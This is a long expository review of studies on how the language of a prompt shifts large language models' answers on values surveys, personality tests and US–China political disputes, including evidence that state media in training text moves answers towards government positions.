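Jia and colleagues varied the language and the assigned culture separately, which neither of the other studies did in full. In July 2025 they gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy. The models had to answer as a bilingual person who had grown up in either China or the United States. They wrote the prompt in English or Chinese and collected 100 answers from each model for each combination of language and culture.

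GPT-4o and DeepSeek both gave higher ratings in English than in Chinese, whichever cultural persona they were given. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o's likelihood of recommending a therapist averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and DeepSeek's averaged 70 and 46. A persona therefore doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of language. This weakens the objection to Sun and Wang's second experiment, although Jia and colleagues used bilingual personas and a different task.

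If English changes a model's answers by making it take an American perspective, an American persona should move the answers in the same direction as English does. DeepSeek's answers fit this prediction. Its likelihood of recommending a therapist averaged 65 with an American persona and 52 with a Chinese one. GPT-4o's answers don't fit, because it rated the friend as slightly more depressed in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7) but slightly less depressed with an American persona than with a Chinese one (66.3 against 68.6). So at least in this model, changing the language seems to have a different effect from assigning a nationality.

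These results all depend on a single message, and its English and Chinese versions may not mean quite the same thing. The Chinese version translates "energy" as *lìqi*, which usually refers to physical strength, so the message may sound more like tiredness than depression. Two bilingual speakers checked the translation, but a small difference in emphasis could still affect all 400 Chinese answers.

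Translating the Chinese text back into English can reveal such differences. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* used this check in a study of how seven freely downloadable models rate humans and AI. In English, the models rated humans as more emotionally perceptive than AI by 0.435 on the study's measure, while in Chinese the gap was almost zero. But the Chinese phrase *shàn jiě rén yì* suggests being considerate more than being sensitive to emotions, so the models may have been rating a different quality. On intrinsic worth, the models favoured humans in both languages, but more strongly in English. Translation doesn't obviously explain that difference, because the back-translation matched the English.

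### Opposite shifts on a personality test

A study published in Royal Society Open Science in 2026 found language effects that are hard to explain by translation alone. According to a Hungarian news report, PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, researchers in China gave five chatbots the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-question personality test, in English and Chinese. They also tested the French chatbot Le Chat in French, and repeated every test 30 times. One of the five broad traits the test measures is openness, a liking for new ideas, art and imagination. Openness is not a value orientation, but the model rates statements on a scale, as in a values survey.

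| Openness, on a five-point scale | English | Chinese | Change from English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |

GPT-4o scored higher than DeepSeek on openness in English and lower in Chinese, so which model is more "open" depends on the language of the test. This matters in practice because people increasingly use such tests to compare AI systems and support claims about governance, as *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) notes.

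The opposite shifts are evidence against a simple cultural explanation. If Chinese text expressed one cultural outlook and every model reproduced it when answering in Chinese, both scores should have moved in the same direction. They should also have done so if the translation made the statements sound stronger or weaker. Either influence might still be present, but in at least one model, something specific to that model must have outweighed it.

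It is still possible that the models learned different perspectives from different Chinese texts. But this cultural explanation would fit almost any pattern of scores unless researchers could say in advance which texts should raise or lower openness.

Post-training is another possible explanation. All five chatbots generally described themselves as cooperative, reliable and emotionally stable, and the news report suggests that developers' alignment and safety work may partly explain this. Each model in the table scored higher in the main language of its developer's country, perhaps because the developer had trained its manner most thoroughly in that language. This is a guess based on only two models, and Sun and Wang's results don't show a general home-language pattern. In their relationship experiment, the Chinese model Kimi gave lower ratings in Chinese than in English, while GPT-4.1 gave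 higher ratings in Chinese.

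## Surveys in many languages: consistency, and match with local opinion

The dispute over English and Chinese was mainly about whether a model's answers change with the language at all. Surveys covering more languages can also show whether any changes bring the answers closer to those of local people.

*Cross-language consistency* is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in every language tested. *Local match* is how close a model's answers in a language are to those of people in a country where that language is spoken. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if most people in Turkey agreed with a statement and most people in the Netherlands disagreed, a model that disagreed in both languages would be consistent but match only the Dutch. A model that agreed in Turkish and disagreed in Dutch would be inconsistent but match both countries, while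 one that did the reverse would be just as inconsistent and match neither. Inconsistency is therefore not evidence that a model has absorbed local values.

### Twenty-four statements in eight languages

Labat and colleagues used human-translated questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Each question had five possible answers. The researchers tried all 120 orders of those answers, two ways of labelling them (letters or numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages. For each prompt, they took the option whose label had the highest probability as the model's answer.

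More than thirty freely downloadable models answered ten of the questions. The researchers counted how often each model gave its most common answer. Picking at random would give 20 percent. Only seven models exceeded 40 percent, and these answered 14 more questions. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer in 59 percent of the prompts. When the researchers merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", the figure was 77 percent, compared with 40 percent for random picks.

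Larger models were generally more consistent. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the figure rose from 44 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 59 percent for the 72-billion one. With the answers merged, however, the 7-billion model scored 69 percent and the 32-billion model only 64 percent. Some of the gain from size therefore comes from choosing more consistently between "agree" and "strongly agree", which matters little for a model's position.

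Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made a larger difference. On the first ten questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave its most common answer 63 percent of the time with instruction tuning and 28 percent without it. The untuned version's answers depended mostly on the order of the options. They had 1.47 bits of uncertainty (a coin toss has one), and knowing the order removed 0.93 bits. For the tuned version, knowing the order removed only 0.20 of 0.87 bits. Tuning seems to have taught the model to choose an option for its content rather than its position.

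Gemma 2 27B and Aya Expanse 32B are both large and tuned, but they reached only 25 and 23 percent, barely better than chance. These scores may reflect the method more than the models, because the researchers looked only at the probability of the first token, a measure that had misrepresented a version of Gemma in the knowledge test described earlier.

### Which statements divide the languages

To separate the effect of language from variation that occurs regardless of language, Labat and colleagues calculated mutual information, which is how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a model always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four, its answers have one bit of uncertainty, and knowing the language removes all of it. If it agrees half the time in every language, the uncertainty is also one bit, but knowing the language removes none.

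The table gives averages over the seven steadiest models, with the answers merged into agree, neutral and disagree.

| Statement | Uncertainty (bits) | Removed by knowing the language |
|---|---|---|
| You need a job to develop your talents fully | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| Adult children have the main duty to care for an ill parent | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| Work should always come first, even at the cost of spare time | 1.34 | 0.39 |
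| Having children is a duty to society | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| Employers should prefer nationals to immigrants when jobs are scarce | 1.15 | 0.26 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 |

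The four statements that divide the languages most are about work and family. On the last three statements, the models hardly ever changed their answers, so there was little variation for language to explain. For the statement about men's right to a job, disagreement was the most common answer from all seven models in all eight languages. The models' answers varied as much on the statement about environmental threats as on the one about the duty to have children, but language explained much less of the variation. A researcher who asked the question about environmental threats once in each language could easily mistake a layout effect for a cultural difference.

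The two statements about scarce jobs have almost the same wording, but the models answered consistently across languages only on the one about sex, not the one about nationality. Labat and colleagues suggest that training against harmful output makes some answers the same in every language. That would fit this pair if developers treat sex discrimination as the clearer case. It fits the environmental statements less well, because the models were consistent on paying to prevent pollution but not on whether environmental threats are exaggerated or whether it is too difficult for "someone like me" to do much about the environment.

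The nationality question also changes meaning between languages, because the English questionnaire asks about British people and the questionnaires for other countries ask about their own nationals. Four more of the 24 items ask about concern for groups such as the elderly or the unemployed "in Great Britain", so part of any difference on these five items could come from the country named rather than the language.

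The effect of language also depended on the model. On caring for an ill parent, Llama 3.1 70B's most common answer was to agree in all eight languages, while Qwen 2.5 7B agreed in two, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. On putting work first, Mistral Nemo agreed in five languages and Qwen 2.5 72B in none. The models should have differed less if each language gave every model the same values.

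Labat and colleagues conclude that language predicts the answer better than any other feature of the prompt they varied. That conclusion depends on how they adjusted the figures. Before adjustment, measured in bits, the order of the options reduced uncertainty about the answer slightly more than language did in four of the seven models. The adjustment favours language because it divides the effect of order by a larger number, to account for there being 120 orders but only eight languages. A safer conclusion is that language and order mattered about equally, while labels and prompt endings hardly mattered.

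Untuned models showed much weaker language effects. On the ten questions given to every model, knowing the language removed 0.015 bits of uncertainty for Llama 3.1 70B before tuning and 0.24 bits afterwards. Tuning may not have created the differences between languages, because any leaning a model has in Czech or French is hard to detect if its answers mostly follow the order of the options.

### What a translation can change

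Official survey translations avoid many errors and ensure that models and people get the same questions. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, the latest wave of the World Values Survey exists in more than 50 translations. Countries that took part in earlier waves keep their wording for repeated questions, which makes their answers easier to compare over time.

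Even official translations can differ in meaning. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the German version of a question about casual sex refers to frequently changing partners, while the Arabic version refers to sex outside marriage. Such differences can make a model's values seem to change with the language. They can also create a false match with local opinion. If a harsher German wording makes both Germans and a model less approving, their answers will shift in the same direction even if the model has learned nothing about German opinion.

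Machine translation raises the opposite problem, because the model may read a question that no survey respondent saw. The second Spanish and French translations mentioned earlier, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested, came from the program DeepL. For nearly every model, answers to the official and machine-translated versions had a correlation between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. The main exception was GPT-3.5 in French, at 0.83. Machine translation therefore preserves most of the pattern, but a correlation ignores any shift that affects all answers equally. If the new French version made a model agree half a point more strongly with every statement, the correlation would still be 1, even though the model's position would appear to have changed.

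Answer habits, as well as translations, can differ between languages. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* points out that earlier consistency studies, including Labat and colleagues', didn't vary the form of the question together with whether its wording was positive or negative. They also used only one way of reading each reply, so a difference in answer habits could look like one in judgment.

Another problem with measuring local match is deciding whose opinions count as local. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) used languages largely tied to one surveyed country, such as Indonesian, Amharic and Shona. It left out languages shared by many countries, such as Spanish, because text in them may contain very different values. Most large studies include at least some shared languages and choose one country to represent each.

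### Prompt language against country persona

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran the most detailed test of whether models' answers match local opinion. They gave 24 items from Hofstede's questionnaire and 39 from the World Values Survey to ten models from the United States, China and Europe, all now outdated. They paired each of 11 languages with one country or region, including Hindi with India, Portuguese with Brazil, and Arabic with Egypt (or, in Hofstede's data, the Arab countries as a group). Native speakers corrected the machine-translated parts of the prompts. Only one of the 16 earlier multilingual studies the researchers reviewed had done this, and it covered only English and Arabic.

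Each item had four versions: three in the local language (with no perspective, with an instruction to answer as a human, and with a country persona) and one in English with a country persona. The researchers ran each version 12 times and collected 332,640 responses. They dropped the version with no perspective from most of their analysis because the models switched between answering as people and as machines. When asked how important leisure time was, GPT-4 sometimes answered "very important" and sometimes "not at all important", explaining that an artificial intelligence doesn't need any.

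The study measured local match with two correlations, both averaged over the models. The first is calculated for one question at a time and shows how closely the model's answers vary across the 11 countries as people's answers do. The second is calculated for one country at a time, over 23 World Values Survey questions, and shows how closely the model gives high and low ratings to the same questions as people there.

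| Prompt | Across countries: Hofstede dimensions | Across countries: World Values Survey questions | Within the target country | Gain over prompts aimed at other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 | +0.08 |
| English, country persona | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.55 | +0.16 |
| Local language, country persona | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 | +0.16 |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. The match with local opinion was 0.47 when prompts were in the country's own language, and averaged 0.39 when they were in other countries' languages. Prompt language therefore added only 0.08, half as much as a persona did. The models' answers matched Russian opinion less well in Russian than in the other languages.

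Adding the local language to a persona brought no clear benefit. Within countries, the combination scored 0.57 and the English persona 0.55. This difference is small, since the two conditions differed by 0.01 even in the United States, where both use the same English prompt. Across countries, the combination did worse than the English persona.

This happened even though prompt language changed the answers about as much as a persona did. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, the changes from language were largely unrelated to the differences between people in those countries, so they could obscure the useful changes from the persona. As a rough calculation, if a persona produces differences between countries that correlate 0.53 with people's, and the prompt language adds differences of equal size that are unrelated to people's, the correlation falls to 0.53 divided by the square root of 2,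 or about 0.37. The actual correlation on the Hofstede dimensions was even lower, at 0.28.

Adding a persona helped much more on some subjects than on others. On power distance, the average correlation was −0.04 with prompt language alone and 0.62 with an English persona. On long-term orientation, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.38. Individual figures are uncertain because they are based on at most 11 countries, and with so few, a single correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The ranking of the three prompts is more reliable because it was much the same for both questionnaires and most models.

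A persona can also produce caricature. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama, answering as a Russian, sometimes began with "Comrade". A stereotype may still move a model's answers closer to local opinion, so a better match doesn't prove that the model understands the country well.

### The pull towards four countries

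Whatever the prompt, the models' answers were usually closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. With prompt language alone, the average match with these four countries was between 0.68 and 0.75. Brazil came next at 0.35. The Chinese models showed the same pattern.

The next table compares each match with the target country to the match with the United States, for the seven countries outside this group.

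| Target | Local language: match with target | Local language: match with the United States | English persona: match with target | English persona: match with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Brazil | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| China | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| India | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Iran | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Russia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
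| Turkey | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

A user who asked in Hindi therefore got answers much closer to Americans' than to Indians', and telling the model to answer as an Indian didn't help. Only the Arab persona overcame the tendency toward American answers, and its answers matched Iranian opinion (0.67) better than Egyptian opinion (0.48). The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the survey didn't ask four questions about sexual morals in Egypt. They still suggest that the persona reflected a generic conservative society more than Egypt in particular.

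Japan is a surprising member of the group, since most studies find that models lean towards Western views. But Japanese people's average answers to these questions are close to those of Germans, Americans and the Dutch, so the models' resemblance to the four countries may be a single result, not four independent ones. The choice of questions also helped to set this group apart. Ten of the 23 ask whether acts such as abortion, divorce or casual sex are justifiable, and the researchers picked them because countries differ widely on them. With more questions about the economy or children's upbringing, the gap between these four countries and the rest might have been smaller.

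On some of these questions, the models match local opinion poorly because their answers are highly consistent. People's views varied more between countries on homosexuality than on any other question in the study. The models rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, and changing only the language made little difference. Labat and colleagues found the same consistency on same-sex parents. This suits a developer who wants a model to defend equal treatment everywhere, but not a researcher who wants to simulate Egyptian opinion. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn take no position on whether answers ought to vary with the language.

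### When answers cluster by language

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, an early draft by Han and Liu, reports a much stronger language effect. Han and Liu gave 260 World Values Survey questions to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Each model answered every question 300 times in each of the three versions. When they mapped each combination of model and language by the similarity of its answers, the combinations clustered more by language than by model. DeepSeek's English answers were closer to GPT's English answers than to its own Chinese answers.

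Yet on most individual questions, the answers in English and Chinese hardly differed. The answers can still cluster by language because clustering depends on relative distances. If the four models agree almost completely within each language, a moderate number of questions with different answers in English and Chinese is enough to separate the two groups. Some of the 260 items are also factual, such as what kind of problem Amnesty International deals with. A competent model should answer these the same way in any language, so they raise its apparent consistency without measuring its values.

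The two Chinese versions came from the questionnaires used in mainland China and Taiwan, and the models answered them almost identically. This makes it less likely that a few badly worded Chinese items caused the gap with English. It also means the models can't match both populations on questions where mainland Chinese and Taiwanese people disagree. The researchers had to leave some sensitive questions out of the mainland version because the survey hadn't asked them in mainland China, and these may be the questions where the two populations differ most.

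Han and Liu also compared the models with about 6,800 respondents from the three places, using a statistical model that estimates a position from each respondent's whole set of answers. Changing the language shifted the models' positions, but in every language all four models were still clearly separate from the local respondents' average.

In another experiment, the researchers put a short political argument before some of the questions. One liberal text presented the economic benefits of immigration, and a conservative one reported public worries about it. The conservative texts changed the models' answers most in English, and the liberal texts changed them most in simplified Chinese. This may be because the models already answer more liberally in English, which leaves liberal arguments less room to change their answers and conservative arguments more.

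### Chinese values in six languages

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, used dilemmas instead of statements. They started from the twelve "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, which include harmony, patriotism, equality and the rule of law. A DeepSeek model used topics from the newspaper *People's Daily* to write situations with two possible actions, one that upholds the value and one that sacrifices it for personal or short-term gain. Student reviewers removed poor examples, and others checked the translations. This produced 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages.

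The table shows how strongly four small or medium-sized models supported the actions that uphold the values. Higher scores mean more support.

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

None of the four models had its highest scores in Chinese, though we would expect that if asking in Chinese brought out Chinese values. The two Qwen models were fairly steady across languages. Mistral's support was almost 28 points lower in Chinese than in Russian, and Llama's was notably weak in Arabic. Mistral and Llama both learned mainly from English text, so poor understanding of the dilemmas could explain some of the variation.

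The test provides little evidence that models match local opinion, because no Chinese people answered the dilemmas. Many of the values are also popular far beyond China, and the competing action is often plainly selfish. A model that prefers honesty to a quick profit would score high without having a particularly Chinese outlook.

Xu and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity as the models answered. They compared the internal states that the two kinds of action produced in Chinese, then pushed the models towards the kind that supports the values. This increased support for the values in the other five languages too. The models therefore seem to use at least some of the same internal processes for these choices in all six languages, even in models whose answers differ from one language to another.

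### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies comes from differences in what they count. In an invented example, two models answer 20 statements in English and Turkish. Each model gives different answers in the two languages on three statements, the same three for both. Within either language, the two models differ on only one statement. Each model is then 85 percent consistent across languages, yet the answers cluster by language, since changing the language alters three answers and changing the model alters one. If most Turkish people agree with the new answer on only one of the three statements, switching to Turkish also makes the match with local opinion worse. Three studies of the same 80 answers could therefore correctly report high consistency, clustering by language, and a worse local match.

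The choice of questions matters just as much. Moore and colleagues covered far more subjects than Labat and colleagues did, and found large models relatively consistent across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. A set that broad will include many questions on which models' answers rarely change with the language. Labat and colleagues' 24 statements include several on work and family, where language made the most difference. If they had used only the statements on equality, the same models would have looked perfectly consistent across languages.

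Results also differ between models. Labat and colleagues found large gaps between tuned and untuned versions of one model, and Xu and colleagues found much larger language effects in Mistral than in Qwen. Even studies with similar designs have reached different results on whether models match local opinion better when asked in the local language. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn describe a 2023 study in which an early ChatGPT generally did, and a study by Anthropic that found no consistent improvement. Their own average gain of 0.08 falls between those two results, with changes ranging from −0.10 for Russia to +0.17 for India.

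## Why the language of the question changes the answer

When a model answers differently in two languages, there are four likely causes. The training text in each language may contain different opinions. The developer may have concentrated its post-training on English and a few other languages. The model may be less accurate in less common languages. Or the two versions of the question may not mean quite the same thing.

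Several of these causes can operate at once, but each should produce a different pattern. Weak comprehension should make answers erratic, while opinions learned from text should shift them in a consistent direction. Post-training concentrated on English should make answers in English differ from those in all other languages, and a translation error should affect only the items that contain it.

### Comprehension and translation

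Models understand some languages less well than others. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), all five models tested answered questions about the same content less well in languages with less available text than in English. But scarcity of text doesn't fully explain the differences between languages. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tested how accurately models judge values in different languages, and GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst language. Qwen-3.5-Plus was weak in English but led the other models in Thai. Claude Opus 4.6 did poorly in Urdu, although its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had done well.

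Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, separated comprehension from translation. They gave 13 freely downloadable models moral dilemmas in six languages. One set needed no translation because it exists natively in each language, along with the judgments of people who speak it. They scored how well the models' judgments matched the majority's, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

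Translation can't explain these gaps, and the Hindi score suggests that different moral views don't fully explain them either. The models had to decide whether an action was permissible. If people's verdicts were evenly split, guessing at random would score about 0.5 on this measure, and giving the same answer every time would score about 0.33. The Hindi score of 0.32 therefore looks more like a failure to handle the task than a different moral outlook.

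Weak comprehension probably explains some of the differences in models' Hindi or Arabic answers. It is a less convincing explanation for Mandarin, which has far more training text, and it doesn't predict which way an answer will shift.

### Post-training

Labat and colleagues found much stronger language effects in a tuned model than in its untuned version, so post-training is a plausible cause. If developers post-train a model mainly in English, its answers in other languages might stay closer to the opinions in its original training text.

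Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether training a model in English affects the opinions it gives in other languages. They used 239 statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, taken from voting advice applications, which are online tools that match voters with parties. Of 15 models, all now outdated, they analysed the six whose answers were steady across wordings. These models' opinions hardly differed between languages. The clearest exception was environmental protection, which they supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

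Weeber and colleagues trained two small models on statements from English-language party manifestos, producing a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five languages tested. This is good evidence that post-training in English alone also changes a model's opinions in other languages. But all five languages are Western European, so the result might not hold for Turkish or Chinese.

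The type of post-training also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models acquire most of their value profile during supervised fine-tuning, when they learn to imitate example replies. The next stage usually teaches a model to prefer some replies over others. With widely used data, this stage changed the models' values very little because the preferred and rejected replies expressed similar values, but pairs that contrasted more sharply did change them. A developer could therefore unintentionally give a model different leanings in two languages if the example replies in those languages expressed different values, although transfer between languages would work against this.

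Developers can also train models to answer more consistently across languages. The method in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) raised a Qwen model's consistency between English and Chinese from 68.9 to 72.3 percent on a knowledge test. The paper warns that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

### Eleven models on disputes between the United States and China

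*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative test of these explanations. It tested five American models, five Chinese models and one European model, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven disputes between the United States and China.

Each statement compares two outcomes. For example, one version says that a formal US promise to defend Taiwan would do more to protect stability in the Taiwan Strait than to harm it, and a second version reverses the comparison. The models answered each version 64 times in English and 64 times in Mandarin, with varying phrases before and after the statement. Guey and colleagues scored the answers from −2, for full support of China's position, to +2, for full support of the American one. A model that agrees equally strongly with both versions of a statement averages zero.

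All 11 models were closer to China's position in Mandarin than in English. The shift averaged 0.84 points and ranged from 0.49 to 1.32. The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country, since the Chinese models were on average 0.87 points closer to China's position than the American ones. But every developer except OpenAI had only one model in the test, and *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* notes that a company's region also influences which languages and texts it trains on.

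Comparing only English and Mandarin can't show whether the shift came from using Mandarin or from not using English. Switching to any other language means translating the questions, and probably also means less post-training and weaker comprehension. If those things caused the shift, a language unconnected to the disputes should produce a similar one. To test this, Guey and colleagues asked all 11 models the same questions in Portuguese. The average shift towards China was only 0.12 points, about one-seventh of the Mandarin shift, and it appeared in only eight models. Most of the Mandarin shift must therefore come from something specific to Mandarin.

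Subtracting the Portuguese shift leaves 0.72 points, which is only a rough estimate of the part of the shift specific to Mandarin. Portuguese is much closer to English than Mandarin is, so its shift may understate the effect of leaving English. Portuguese also isn't entirely neutral, because one of the disputes concerns alternatives to the dollar among the BRICS countries, which include Brazil. A language as distant from English as Mandarin would be a stricter control. Chinese as written in Taiwan would also be useful, because it would help separate the effect of the language from that of the mainland's media.

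The control also can't rule out an effect of the Chinese wording. The English item on the dollar mentions a "destabilizing challenge" to the global economy, while the Chinese version has a phrase closer to "destructive shock". That harsher description is easier to reject, which favours China. But the Chinese version of the Xinjiang item leaves out "genuine" before "human rights concerns". This should make the American position easier to accept, yet the models' answers still moved strongly towards China. Wording may affect individual items, but it doesn't seem to explain the overall pattern.

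The average hides large differences between subjects, which can be calculated from the published scores.

| Dispute | Average shift towards China's position in Mandarin |
|---|---|
| Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme | 1.4 |
| Territorial claims in the South China Sea | 1.3 |
| Sanctions over Xinjiang | 1.1 |
| Tariffs on Chinese goods | 0.9 |
| Alternatives to the dollar | 0.6 |
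| Restrictions on semiconductors | 0.3 |
| Defence of Taiwan | 0.2 |

On Taiwan and semiconductors, Claude and Grok even moved towards the American position in Mandarin. Grok seems to have moved partly because Mandarin made it express its positions on Taiwan, semiconductors and the dollar more strongly, whichever country they favoured. Its averages on all three were about one point from neutral in English and between 1.6 and 1.8 points from neutral, on the same side, in Mandarin.

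A greater tendency to say "yes" in Mandarin could explain some of the shift, although Guey and colleagues argue that the reversed statements cancel it out. If a model favours the American side in English but agrees with both versions of a statement in Mandarin, its score falls to zero, which counts as a move towards China. GPT-4o-mini's scores fit this pattern. Its score on the Belt and Road programme went from +1.23 in English to 0 in Mandarin, and its score on the dollar, where it had favoured China in English, went from −0.80 to 0. The model seems to have lost its English positions in Mandarin without adopting China's.

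Neutral replies cause a similar problem, because they also count as zero. ByteDance's Seed shifted the most, but it took no side in 58 percent of its replies. Its English averages were close to zero on six of the seven disputes, so it mostly moved from neutrality to China's side. Other models did switch sides. Grok went from +1.12 in English to −1.63 in Mandarin on the Belt and Road programme, which is too far below zero to result from agreeing with both versions. The 0.84 points therefore combine switched sides with positions that appeared in only one language.

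The direction of the shift is well supported by other work. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* found that all nine models it tested, including the two from outside China, followed the Chinese state's account more often when prompted in Chinese. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese than in English, so the main difference was in what they said about a subject rather than whether they would discuss it.

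### From state media to a model's answers

The shift in Mandarin could come from the Chinese text in the models' training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in stages in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, May 2026). The figures here come from the study's companion website.

The researchers first looked for state media in training text. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese part of the collection and about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

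Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so the researchers tested these models indirectly. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether the models produced the second half. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests that the companies had not filtered out the state's material.

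To test cause and effect, the researchers trained Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, further on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model in nearly 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In an example from the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model said it is, while the model trained further on state media said China is a democracy. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems.

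This experiment is the strongest part of the argument because the researchers changed only the training text. But it probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers acknowledge that recently added documents are more likely to influence a model, and ordinary training mixes the state's articles with everything else.

Next they checked whether commercial models showed the expected pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 percent of comparisons.

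Finally, the researchers compared 37 countries, each with a language spoken mainly there. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but the language made little difference where the press was free. Like the Portuguese control, this comparison shows that asking in a country's own language isn't enough to produce praise for its government.

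These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers, Solomon Messing, repeated them with 2026 models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. This correlation is very strong, but countries with less press freedom also differ in other ways. For example, foreigners may write most of the English text about Turkmenistan, which could make the English answers unusually critical. The Chinese experiments make the training explanation more convincing than the correlation could on its own.

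*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset showing how much of the web text used for training comes from state media. Pages from state outlets' websites, including those of independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, made up 17.8 percent of all pages in Uyghur, 8.3 percent in Turkmen, 7.8 percent in Belarusian and 5.3 percent in Arabic, but only 1.0 percent in Russian and 0.2 percent in Chinese.

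The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the one Waight and colleagues found. The two studies searched different collections and also counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues matched the text itself, so they could also find copies on other websites. Counting only state websites may therefore greatly understate how much of the state's wording a model is trained on.

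A large share of state media in a language doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, and any propaganda may come from outside the country where people speak the language. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the share is 7.7 percent, all from independent broadcasters. The dataset classes Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as state-controlled, after a reclassification in 2025, so the Uyghur figure doesn't show which government's views are most common.

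In English, state media accounted for only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of pages in each web crawl. Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent publishers blocked web crawlers.

State media can also influence a model's answers without being in its training data, if the model looks up articles before it replies. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 which country owned various disputed territories, and let them retrieve state media from the country associated with the language of the question. The answers differed most between languages when the models retrieved the English-language articles that states publish for foreign readers. Someone who compares a chatbot's answers across languages with web search turned on may therefore be measuring what the search returned rather than what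 the model learned.

### Whether this applies to general values

We can't infer much about values such as individualism from findings about political disputes. A government usually has an official line on its territory and leaders, and can make its media repeat it. It is much less likely to have one on how important leisure is in an ideal job. Most of the Chinese text about work and family in a model's training data probably comes from people who disagree with one another, so it may not shift the model's answers in any one direction. Even among the US-China disputes, the average shift ranged from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

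The studies of general values fit this explanation. Sun and Wang found almost no average difference between English and Chinese on expectations of change, and none of the four models that Xu and colleagues tested supported China's official values most strongly in Chinese. Guey and colleagues asked their 11 models whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy, and all leaned slightly towards autonomy. But they asked only in English, so the result doesn't show whether the language changes the answers to such questions.

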